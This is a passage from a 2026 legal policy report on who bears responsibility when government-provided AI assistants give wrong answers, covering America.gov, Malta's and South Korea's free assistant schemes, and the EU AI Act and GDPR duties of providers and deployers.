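Under M-25-22, an agency's new AI contracts must bar the supplier from using non-public government data to train its commercial models without permission. They must also let the agency monitor how the system performs and move its data elsewhere. These terms give the agency some control over the supplier, but they do not protect a person who reads a wrong answer.

OMB added rules for language models in December 2025 to carry out an order by Trump against what he calls "woke AI". Suppliers must provide basic documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. The models should be truthful on factual questions and free of hidden partisan judgements. These principles are relevant to the election dispute, but they are mainly conditions the government imposes on its suppliers. If officials told a truthful model not to discuss the 2020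 result, Google and xAI could still meet their obligations even though the public would get no answer.

GSA has since written its own contract clause for AI, which it issued around the start of October, ahead of formal rulemaking, so that officials could use it in new contracts at once (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). People who had commented on earlier proposals were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). America.gov had opened a few days earlier, so the clause may not cover the agreements behind the site.

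Congress could ask the two companies how the government configured their models, but a November executive order has made that harder. Will (2026) reports in *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* that contractors must now tell the White House about requests from Congress and follow its instructions on what to withhold. Under the order, agencies should consider ending the contracts of firms that do not comply, or barring them from future work. A government has a fair interest in protecting secrets that its suppliers hold, but here the White House could tell the suppliers what to keep from Congress about a chatbot that its own office built.

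### Does America.gov count now?

GSA can reasonably argue that the current chatbot is not high-impact because, like GOV.UK Chat, it makes no official decisions.

Suppose a man retires at 65 and keeps his old employer's health insurance for a few years. He asks America.gov whether he can wait to join Part B of Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, and the chatbot wrongly answers yes. He waits, with that answer as the principal basis for his decision. Insurance from a former employer does not usually protect him from the late-enrolment penalty, which adds 10 per cent to his premium for each full year he waits, normally for as long as he has Part B.

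OMB's definition refers to "decisions or actions", which could cover what he did. But the safeguards are designed for cases where an agency acts on someone, and an appeal makes little sense if no agency has decided anything. GSA would probably win this argument today, though the man's case is a good reason to apply the testing and monitoring duties anyway.

Medicare law may give him a better chance of help. American courts rarely hold the government to wrong advice, but Congress lets officials correct an enrolment mistake caused by a federal employee's or agent's error. He would have to persuade them that the exception covers a chatbot, and he would need a copy of the answer.

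### When the site starts taking applications

The argument becomes much weaker once people can apply for services through the site. The government plans to add Medicare enrolment, passport applications and tools to track them in 2027. Passport applications may come sooner. FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026) reports that Mary Bati, the studio's chief information officer, said online applications would begin to go live in December 2026 and reach most Americans by the end of 2027.

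M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when agencies use it in applications for critical federal services and benefits, but an agency can rebut the presumption. The government might say, as Bati already has, that the White House, the studio and GSA "don't own" the functions the site will offer, and that the site is a doorway to the State Department, which decides passport applications.

The State Department issues passports. If it wrongly refuses one, the applicant can challenge the refusal, and the chatbot's role may not matter much. But the chatbot might send a woman to the wrong form, or tell her that she does not qualify, so that the State Department never receives an application. She would then have no refusal to challenge. The State Department could say that it did not run the chatbot, and GSA could say that it does not decide who gets a passport.

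A single sign-in creates a similar problem. If Login.gov cannot verify a person, they may lose access to every service behind it at once, even though no agency has rejected them. Robles (2026), in *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov*, reports that a group of former officials wants the government to change the systems that decide eligibility and enrol people, as well as the portal. Their proposal addresses a limit of any portal, since a better chatbot cannot correct a wrong decision by the benefits system behind it.

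OMB could prevent much of this in the guidance it must give agencies by 28 December. It could treat the chatbot as high-impact wherever it can start, route or stop an application, and require a dated record of what the applicant was told. It could also make GSA the first point of contact for every complaint and require it to find out whether the model, the search, the instructions or another agency's page caused the error.

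## Malta and South Korea: governments that give the public a general AI assistant

Malta and South Korea are helping people use general assistants run by companies, unlike America.gov, which is the government's own website. These assistants will answer questions on anything from taxes to health. If an answer does harm, the government can argue that it only paid for the product. That argument is stronger for Malta, which gives people subscriptions to existing products, than for South Korea, which set the specifications and is connecting the assistants to its own systems.

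### Malta's course and free subscription

On 16 May 2026, Malta launched *AI għal Kulħadd* ("AI for All"), a free online course of about two hours for citizens and residents aged 14 and over. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), a public body that both promotes and regulates technology, runs the scheme and developed the course with the University of Malta. People who finish the course can choose a year of either ChatGPT Plus (OpenAI's paid plan) or Microsoft 365 Personal (which includes the Copilot assistant), according to the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026).

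In GovInsider's *Malta gave every citizen AI. Now what?*, MDIA's chief executive, Kenneth Brincat, describes the subscription as a carrot to get people through the course. By early July, 15,839 people had earned a subscription, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). By November, about 32,000 had finished the course, roughly 6 per cent of those eligible. Malaysia has since announced free subscriptions for 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026).

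A participant's guide, Zheng's *How to Claim One Year of ChatGPT Plus in Malta* (2026), describes the process:

1. The participant watches a video message from the minister, which they cannot skip, and signs in with their government electronic identity (eID).
2. They let the programme see their eID details, answer questions about matters such as employment and education, and accept the scheme's terms.
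3. They accept the terms of Coursera, the company that hosts the lessons, and pass an exam on each of three short courses.
4. They choose a product and receive a code by email.
5. If they choose ChatGPT Plus, they activate it on OpenAI's own site.

### Who has promised what

In the last step, the user enters into a contract with the company. OpenAI applies its ordinary terms to promotional codes, and under its *Europe Terms of Use* a Maltese resident contracts with OpenAI Ireland. Users under 18 need a parent's permission, although the government offers the scheme from age 14.

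OpenAI promises reasonable skill and care, but warns users not to substitute its answers for professional advice and makes them responsible for checking accuracy. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 objects that OpenAI is shifting the blame for bad medical advice onto users while profiting from a product that sounds like a doctor.

The liability clause gives users more protection than that warning suggests. Even if OpenAI has acted with professional diligence, it accepts responsibility for losses that were caused by its breach of the terms or were reasonably foreseeable when the user signed up. Users can sue in their local courts under their own country's law. A Maltese user of a commercial chatbot therefore has more favourable written terms than a British user of GOV.UK Chat, whose government excludes liability even for some losses it could have foreseen.

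People who use ChatGPT for business get much less protection. OpenAI caps its liability to them at US$100 or what they paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater, and requires disputes to be resolved in San Francisco. For a self-employed plumber with a free subscription, the cap would be $100. Malta's scheme offers extra modules for professionals and entrepreneurs, who may not realise that they lose protection when they follow the course's advice at work.

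On its scheme page, *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)*, MDIA describes the licence as personal and revocable, and accepts no obligation to renew or fund it after 12 months. Under the general rules in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Plus promotions and referrals*, a subscription renews at full price unless the user cancels. If Malta has not negotiated an exception, some participants could be charged for a product they thought was free.

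The government has kept the price secret. In November, the economy minister, Silvio Schembri, refused to publish the agreement with OpenAI because it contained commercially sensitive information, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. He offered to show it in confidence to Darren Carabott, the opposition MP who had asked for it. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, according to Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* (2026). If all 32,000 people who finished had chosen it, a year's subscriptions would cost about $7.7 million at that price, but the government may have paid far less.

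The government receives data from the course. Dylan Seychell, who leads the programme's research, explains in *The philosophy behind Malta's national AI literacy programme* that each learner gets an anonymous profile, and that the government can use the combined results to decide where to invest next. Conversations with ChatGPT go to OpenAI, which can use them to train its models unless the user opts out. Nothing the government or OpenAI has announced suggests that officials can read the conversations.

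A user who never receives a code can ask MDIA for help, but a complaint about a harmful answer goes to OpenAI. OpenAI's terms also direct users to an EU dispute platform that the European Commission closed in July 2025. MDIA's scheme page offers no way to report a harmful answer, so the authority may not hear about faults in the product it distributes.

### South Korea's three assistants

South Korea's scheme is much more ambitious. In July, the science ministry announced a free general chatbot with no usage limit and an AI agent to help people find and apply for public services. Koh (2026) reports in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* that the ministry wants to narrow the digital divide and reduce the country's reliance on foreign companies, which can raise prices or withdraw a service. The programme is open to all 52 million residents and runs through 2030,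 as Stan (2026) reports in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*.

The ministry also restricted which models the companies could use (Nam, 2026, *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*). At least half of the models in a service must be domestic ones that their developers trained independently, and operators must direct at least 30 per cent of the service's model usage to domestic models made by other companies.

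In August, the ministry chose three groups of companies from six applicants, according to Nam (2026), in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*. Their plans differ:

- SK Telecom's A.ll will make phone calls for its users.
- KT's EeumCube will help people find public services. KT is also exploring how it could obtain government documents and submit applications.
- Kakao's Dr. TalkTalk will focus on money. Its trademark filing covers financial advice, help with tax returns and bill payments.

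The public test began later than the ministry's scheduled date of late September. At the start of that month, *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026) reported that it would begin in October. The companies were still testing at the end of November (Nam, 2026, *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle*). They are now carrying out final reviews before a launch on 15 December (The Korea Herald, 2026, *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15*).

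Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the cabinet that the technology would be almost 90 per cent as good as some foreign companies' paid services. AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026) does not report how he arrived at the figure. Because it is a comparison with other products, users cannot tell from it how often an answer will be wrong. Bae added that the service would detect users' locations to offer relevant help. President Lee Jae-myung suggested giving people a "data dividend", an economic benefit in return for sharing records of how they use AI.

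The ministry has discussed privacy and security measures with the operators, according to Telecompaper's *Korea outlines plans for 'AI for Everyone' services*. But the pre-launch announcements leave out who may read a conversation, how to report a dangerous answer and who would pay for any harm it caused. These questions are already causing trouble for Pickle, a private Korean agent that makes bookings and phone calls for its users. Nam reports that some service providers have restricted AI agents because of concerns about accountability, identity checks and personal data.

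### What the AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies both to companies that develop AI and to companies that build products or services with it, so it covers all three operators. Their duties depend on the system:

- **Generative AI:** The operator must tell users in advance that a service uses AI and label what it produces.
- **Very large models:** The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. This applies to models whose training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
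- **High-impact AI:** The operator must manage risks, explain results as far as is technically possible, protect users, provide human supervision and keep records. The category covers systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including health care and official decisions about eligibility for public services.

The labelling duty clearly applies to the new chatbots, but the duties for very large models may not. By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). SK Telecom's A.X K1 has 500 billion parameters, so it would reach the threshold only after training on about 33 trillion tokens, or more if only some of its parameters are active at a time.

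The high-impact category may not cover the assistants either. A chatbot that answers occasional health questions is probably not a health-care system under the Act, and an agent that completes a benefit application doesn't decide whether the applicant qualifies. An operator can ask the science ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, but for these assistants the ministry would be classifying a service it commissioned.

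The ministry can investigate operators and order them to correct violations. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$22,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any. The Act does not create a right to compensation, so an injured user has to rely on older laws.

### Wrong advice about a painkiller

Suppose a 70-year-old woman takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. She asks her AI assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and it answers that a normal dose is fine. But the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and a week later she is in hospital.

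| Possible defendant | If she lives in Malta and uses ChatGPT | If she lives in South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Company that runs the assistant | OpenAI Ireland, for breach of contract or negligence | The operator, for breach of contract or negligence |
| Developer of the model | Another OpenAI company, for negligence | The operator or another Korean company, for negligence |
| State | MDIA, for negligence in choosing, describing or continuing to distribute the product | The government, if an official or a private party entrusted with public duties unlawfully caused the harm through intent or negligence |

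According to *Malta* (Micallef Grimaud, Scicluna and Grima, 2026), the usual defendant in Malta is the person or business that controlled the AI system when it caused the harm. That rule works well when a clinic uses a chatbot to advise a patient. Here the patient used the chatbot herself, so the obvious defendant is OpenAI, which runs the service.

She could argue that OpenAI failed to use reasonable skill and care, and that it could have foreseen a question about two common drugs. To claim negligence, she would have to prove that she was injured, that OpenAI was at fault, and that its fault directly caused the injury. OpenAI would reply that even a careful developer cannot prevent every error, and that it had told her not to rely on the chatbot for professional advice.

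The course could also weaken her claim, even if it made her safer. She has passed an exam on the risks of AI, so a court may think she should have asked a pharmacist. She could answer that the programme's message was mixed. Seychell writes that people in a personal crisis should find a human, but that AI is "good for almost everything else", which most people would take to include a sore knee.

Malta must adopt the revised Product Liability Directive, which imposes strict liability for software, by 9 December 2026. The directive makes complex cases easier to prove, but it may not help someone harmed by a version that was already on the market by then.

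Her claim against MDIA would be harder to win. MDIA didn't write the answer or control the model, and offering a popular product with a safety course isn't obviously careless. She would have a better case if MDIA knew that the chatbot often gave dangerous advice about medicines and kept distributing it without a warning. Even then, MDIA could argue that she would have asked the free version of ChatGPT the same question.

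In South Korea, she might not know which company's model had answered, because the ministry's 30 per cent rule means that an operator may send her question to a rival's model. Unless the operator keeps a record and discloses it, a rule meant to support domestic developers could make it harder to establish who is responsible. It would still be easier for her to bring a claim against the operator, because it offered her the service and Korean law does not let it use standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence. A strict liability claim would probably fail, because the country's product liability statute covers movable goods and software alone is unlikely to count.

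She could seek compensation from the government under the State Compensation Act, but she would have to show that the operator was performing a public duty. Answering a question about ibuprofen looks like ordinary subsidized commercial activity. Her argument would be much stronger if the assistant had obtained an official certificate or filed a benefit application for her. TechSpot's *South Korea is giving its entire population free access to AI* (2026) reports that people will also be able to book doctor's appointments through the assistant. If it treated her bleeding as minor and booked a visit for the following month, she could base her claim on the public service as well as the chatbot's advice.

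### The case for holding the state responsible

People may trust these products more because the government recommends them. Malta's participants must watch a minister's video before registering, and Schembri promotes the assistants as an everyday aid for families, students and workers. In OpenAI's announcement of the partnership (2026), George Osborne, who runs the company's programme for governments, calls intelligence "a national utility". The company benefits from the public's trust in the state, and ministers get credit for providing a popular service. It seems unfair for the user to bear the whole loss when that trust proves mistaken.

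The schemes also reach people who would not have bought the product. MDIA trained older volunteers to teach their peers in parish churches, and South Korea aims its service mainly at people unfamiliar with AI. If one of these people is harmed, the state has helped to expose them to the risk.

This argument does not apply to everyone. About 46.5 per cent of Malta's population used generative AI before the scheme, according to GovInsider, and a course on its limits probably made those people safer. Neither government has shown how many participants are new to AI, so nobody can tell whether the schemes mainly spread the risk or reduce it.

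Payment gives the state bargaining power. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) note in *Terms of (Ab)Use* that individuals must accept a company's terms before they can use its AI service. A government that buys thousands of subscriptions can ask for better terms, such as a compensation fund or regular reports of dangerous health advice. Malta may have done so, but its agreement is secret, so users cannot rely on any protection in it.

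### The case against

A public library buys medical books and lends them for free, but nobody expects it to pay damages when a book lists the wrong dose. A government that issues food vouchers is not responsible for every bad meal they buy. Private companies limit their responsibility in the same way. Revolut, a banking company that offers some customers a ChatGPT subscription, states in its *Promotion terms* that it does not provide the service and is not a party to the user's agreement with OpenAI.

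As with official advice, governments might offer less if they had to pay for every mistake, and then only people with money would have the better assistants. Governments might also demand more control over what the assistants can say. The refusals on America.gov show why it would be bad to give them that control in return. A citizen may be better off with a general assistant that the state pays for but cannot instruct.

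The comparison with a library is limited because a library offers thousands of books, which stay the same after the librarian chooses them. Malta offers two products whose answers depend on each user's circumstances, and the companies can update them at any time. The scheme is more like a voucher that only two shops accept, both recommended by a minister.

### What tips the balance

Four features affect how much responsibility the state should take:

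| Feature | Malta | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Two existing commercial products | Three services from operators the ministry selected |
| Control over design | The companies decide how the products work | The ministry sets the functions it wants and quotas for domestic models |
| Link to public services | None announced | Direct connections to government systems |
| Capacity | The companies supply it | The state supplies chips and plans to help with running costs |

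The link to public services matters most, because a person who uses one app to ask about ibuprofen and obtain a tax certificate cannot easily tell where the company's service ends and the state's begins. The government should answer directly to users when the official services fail, then recover any compensation it pays from the operator if the operator was at fault.

Responsibility also depends on who controls the design. The three Korean operators share 512 Nvidia B200 chips, or about 170 each if split equally, although the ministry originally planned 256 each. Nam warns that operators may have to choose between quality and unlimited free use, because smaller models are cheaper to run but may struggle with complex questions. If an operator used a weaker model to meet a quota or save computing power, the ministry would share responsibility for the result. The operator should still answer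 first for ordinary conversations.

A government that only pays for and endorses an assistant should have a narrower duty. Malta should answer for its choice of products, what its ministers tell people about them, and how it responds to known faults. It should not have to compensate the woman for one wrong answer that it could neither foresee nor stop, and it probably does not count as a deployer under the EU AI Act merely because it distributes subscriptions.

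MDIA is badly placed to judge that response. It is also Malta's main enforcer of the AI Act, so it may have to investigate a product it gives away. Another body should handle complaints about the scheme. Malta's first subscriptions begin to expire in May 2027, and Brincat has said the government has not decided whether to pay for a second year. Before deciding, it could require OpenAI and Microsoft to report serious health errors to an independent regulator, and publish the terms that protect users.

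## European Union law: how duties are divided between developer and public body

The Netherlands and Malta belong to the European Union, whose AI Act sets separate duties for the company that supplies an AI system and the public body that uses it. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties that matter most to benefit claimants until December 2027. Nobody can claim compensation under the Act, so anyone seeking it has to rely on other laws, mainly data protection law, product liability and national rules on suing the state.

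### Providers and deployers

The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) gives most of its duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a city buys finished software, the supplier is normally the provider and the city is the deployer. A public body that builds a system for its own use is both, as the Dutch tax authority would have been with its risk model.

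These definitions have no separate category for contractors. Michigan's agency might have counted as the provider of MiDAS because it ran the system under its own name, even though FAST built it. CSG, which advised the agency and managed the project, would probably have been neither provider nor deployer.

The Act covers only software that infers from its input how to produce an output. Robodebt's simple arithmetic would almost certainly have fallen outside it, and MiDAS's fixed rules for finding fraud might have too. Only the Dutch model, which learned from earlier decisions, clearly fits the definition. A claimant may reasonably find this distinction odd, since Robodebt did great harm without inferring anything.

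### Which benefit systems are high-risk

The Act's fullest set of duties applies to high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities, or firms acting for them, use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list unemployment, sickness, housing and family benefits as examples, but exclude tax remission. The guidelines are not binding, and the final version is due by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

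Adding a human reviewer does not take a public body's system out of the high-risk category. In one of the Commission's examples, software flags sickness benefit claims for possible fraud and a case handler investigates them. The Commission treats the software as high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The same reasoning would apply to the Dutch model, which also only selected people for checks.

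A provider can claim an exemption for a system that performs a narrow or preparatory task, such as translating an application. The European Commission would exempt a chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age, but not one that answers the handler's legal questions about that applicant's claim. The exemption is never available for profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as someone's finances or behaviour, as most fraud-scoring systems do.

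The provider itself decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning and register the exempt system in an EU database, but under the 2026 amendments it no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons there. A claimant who suspects that a provider has wrongly exempted its software will therefore have less public information to work from.

### A city buys a fraud scorer

Suppose a city buys software that scores housing benefit claims for signs of fraud. A caseworker investigates the highest-scoring claims and can suspend payments during the investigation. In 2031, when all the relevant rules will apply, the software gives a high score to a claim from Marta, a cleaner with three employers whose income varies from month to month. The city suspends her benefit for three months, then finds that she reported everything correctly.

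The company is the provider and the city is the deployer. Their main duties come from Articles 16, 26 and 27, whose amended text appears in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, and from the rules on registration and explanation in Articles 49 and 86:

| | Company | City |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, check the training data, test accuracy, write instructions, assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and register it | Check that the company has registered the system, register its own use and assess the effect on fundamental rights |
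| During use | Monitor performance and correct faults | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers with authority to act, check the data it enters and keep logs for at least six months |
| If the system presents a risk | Investigate, correct or withdraw it, and inform the authorities | Suspend it and inform the company and the regulator |
| Directly to Marta | Nothing | Tell her that it uses the system and, on request, explain the system's part in the decision |

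The fundamental rights impact assessment requires the city to describe how it will use the scorer, which groups the scorer will affect and what specific harm it could do to them. The city must also describe its human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, but does not need the regulator's approval. It also publishes a summary in the EU database.

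An honest assessment might have helped in the Netherlands, because officials would have had to consider how the model affected applicants without Dutch citizenship. They might still have overlooked the all-or-nothing repayment rule, because it was not part of the model.

Marta can ask the city for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She can also complain to the market surveillance authority if she believes the city or the company has broken the Act. The authority must take her complaint into account in its supervision, but the Act does not require it to decide her case or restore her benefit. She has to use the ordinary appeals process for that.

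As the table shows, the company has many duties concerning its software but owes none of them directly to Marta. She can question the city, which can question the company. Loi and Spielkamp's objection to public-sector AI therefore still has force, although a regulator now backs up the city and can demand the company's documents.

### When a public body becomes the provider

Under Article 25, the city itself takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

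- It puts its own name or trademark on a system already on the market, although its contract with the supplier can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk, for example by using a general office assistant to rank housing applications.

The original company is then no longer the provider of that system. This could leave the city responsible for testing and documenting software it did not design and does not fully understand. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, reduces this risk by spelling out how the original company must help. The company must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and how the system fails, and give the city access for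 testing. A company that does not comply can be fined.

But none of this applies if the company has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The exception is fair to a company that sells a writing assistant and has never planned for its use in welfare decisions. It also gives every supplier a reason to add such a restriction to its terms. A city that ignored the restriction would have all the provider's duties but no right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs to perform them.

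Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a company that presents its assistant as suitable for almost anything, or promotes it for benefit decisions, cannot keep it out of the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service. The company would then have been the provider of a high-risk system from the beginning.

### A chatbot built on a company's model

An employment agency builds a chatbot on a general-purpose model, writes its instructions, connects it to official web pages and offers it under the agency's name. The agency is the chatbot's provider as well as its deployer, because it developed the system and put it into service. It would still be the provider if it had paid a contractor to do the work, as long as it offered the chatbot under its own name.

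The duties fall mainly into two groups:

- **The agency** must design the chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Article 50 has required this since 2 August 2026. The agency must also make sure that the chatbot marks the text it generates in a form that machines can detect.
- **The model's developer** must keep technical documentation, explain the model's capabilities and limits to those who build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, under Article 53. Article 54 requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

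Article 55 adds duties for developers of models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of South Korea's threshold. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to show compliance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires developers to assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. But systemic risk means harm on a very large scale, so one jobseeker's lost benefit would not qualify.

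None of these duties requires the chatbot's answers to be correct. If it tells a man that he can study full-time and keep his unemployment benefit, and he loses the benefit as a result, the agency may still have complied with Article 50. The developer may also have complied by warning the agency that its model makes such mistakes.

Stricter rules would apply if the chatbot counted as high-risk, which depends on what the agency intends it to do. A chatbot that explains the general rules on benefits is probably outside the category. The European Commission also excludes systems that use anonymised data to match people with suitable services and fill in parts of their applications. But if the agency invites people to enter their circumstances to find out whether they qualify, the chatbot comes much closer to evaluating their eligibility.

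The agency could argue that the answer is not an official evaluation, because a caseworker decides the claim later. That argument is weak when a person reads the answer and never files a claim. The Commission's examples also treat a chatbot that gives case-specific legal answers to a trained official as high-risk. If the agency's argument succeeded, a chatbot that gives the same answers to the claimant might not be high-risk, even though the claimant is less able to spot a mistake.

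If the chatbot is high-risk, Article 25(4) requires the agency and the model's developer to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the developer will provide. This applies to general-purpose models even if they are open source. The agreement would give a European agency a firmer basis for demanding test results than GDS has, as far as the British government's published record shows.

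### Subscriptions for citizens

A government might pay for its residents to use a company's AI assistant for a year, much as Malta has done. The residents would accept the company's terms and ask the assistant whatever they like. The company would have the duties of the assistant's provider and, if it also trained the model, those of the model's developer.

The government is probably not a deployer, because it does not use the assistant under its authority. It does not choose the questions, see the conversations or act on the answers. A resident who asks about a rash is not a deployer either, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Article 2(10) confirms that such users have no deployer duties, as shown in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. So when residents use the assistant privately,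 there is probably no deployer.

Who counts as the deployer depends on who uses the subscription. A self-employed plumber who uses it to write quotes for customers is a deployer, though he has few duties unless his use is high-risk. If the ministry gives accounts to its own caseworkers, it becomes the deployer for their work.

Classifying the government as a distributor would do little to help a resident. Distributors make AI systems available in the course of commercial activity, and a free public scheme may not count as commercial. The Act's main duties for distributors also concern high-risk systems. A resident's question about whether she qualifies for a pension does not by itself make the assistant high-risk, because the relevant category covers use by public authorities or on their behalf.

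The company must therefore disclose that its assistant is AI and meet its duties as a model developer, while the government owes users almost nothing under the Act. This is defensible when the government has no control over the product, but its responsibility for choosing and recommending the assistant has to come from national law or its own promises to users.

The July amendments also affect who investigates a complaint. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now has exclusive power to supervise most assistants whose provider also developed the underlying model. This would normally include ChatGPT, reducing the conflict of interest for Malta's regulator. National authorities remain responsible for many products that one company builds on another's model, including the employment agency's chatbot.

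### What applies now and what has to wait

The Act originally required benefit systems to meet the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. The July amendments delayed this by 16 months:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Model developers' duties in Articles 53 to 55. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure that a chatbot is AI, and the right to complain to a regulator |
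| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for benefit systems, including Articles 25 to 27 |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The amendments did not postpone the parts of the Act that contain the right to an explanation and the registration rules. But both the right and the rules apply only to high-risk systems, so a benefit claimant probably cannot rely on them until December 2027.

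Older systems have much longer to comply. If a supplier puts the first copy of a fraud scorer on the market before December 2027, public bodies can use that design until August 2030 without meeting the high-risk rules, unless someone significantly changes it. The European Parliament and Council confirm that this also covers later copies of the same design, so a city could buy the scorer in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. Public bodies replace software slowly, so many claimants will deal with these older systems first.

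The EU's legislators justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards were late and member states had not set up their regulators in time. This is a good reason to give companies longer to test and certify their products, but a poor one to delay the duty to tell people that software is assessing them, since a city could do this by adding a sentence to a letter.

### Whether a country fines its own public bodies

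A provider or deployer that neglects its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But Article 99, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, lets each member state decide how far regulators can fine public authorities. A regulator could therefore fine the company that supplied Marta's city for its part in a failure without fining the city for its own.

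Like the AI Act, EU data protection law lets each country decide whether and how much to fine public bodies, and countries have chosen differently. The Dutch regulator could fine the tax authority. German federal law exempts public authorities from data protection fines, and Ireland limits the fines on most of its public bodies to €1 million. If countries follow the same pattern under the AI Act, the fines an agency risks for misusing an AI benefit system will depend on which country it is in.

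The €15 million maximum fine does not apply to the duty to carry out an impact assessment. Member states can set their own penalties for an agency that skips the assessment, and regulators can issue warnings and orders instead of fines.

### SCHUFA: when the score is already the decision

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has limited automated decisions since 2018, whether or not the software counts as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. An automated debt notice like those in Robodebt could come under Article 22, though the arithmetic behind it would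 not come under the AI Act.

An agency can try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off each result. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

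The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without legal protection, because the lender, which made the formal decision, might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could deny having decided anything. As Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the scoring agency now has to comply with Article 22 as well. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law validly allowed the practice.

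The ruling makes it difficult for the city to rely on its caseworker's signature in Marta's case. If caseworkers suspend almost every claim with a score above 80, the city has in practice let the software decide. Evidence of how often caseworkers disagree with the score would therefore matter more than the city's written policy on human oversight. The result would be less clear if a high score led only to a check while payments continued, since a check may not affect the claimant seriously enough.

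The ruling does less to hold developers responsible, because it often doesn't apply to companies that sell the tools for judging people rather than the judgements themselves. SCHUFA kept its own database and sold scores to many clients for its own purposes. A contractor that analyses a city's data on the city's instructions usually has a different status in data protection law, which makes the city primarily responsible. A developer that only licenses software for the city to run on its own computers may not process anyone's data at all.

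In a 2025 case about the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. Marta could demand such an explanation from the city, so the city would have good reason to make sure its supplier could provide one.

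The GDPR also lets people claim compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a breach. Marta would have to prove that the city broke data protection law and that this caused her loss. This is currently a more promising route to compensation than anything in the AI Act.

### Why product liability will rarely help a benefit claimant

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether someone downloads it or uses it online. It applies to products first supplied after 9 December 2026. Because liability is strict, an injured person need only show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

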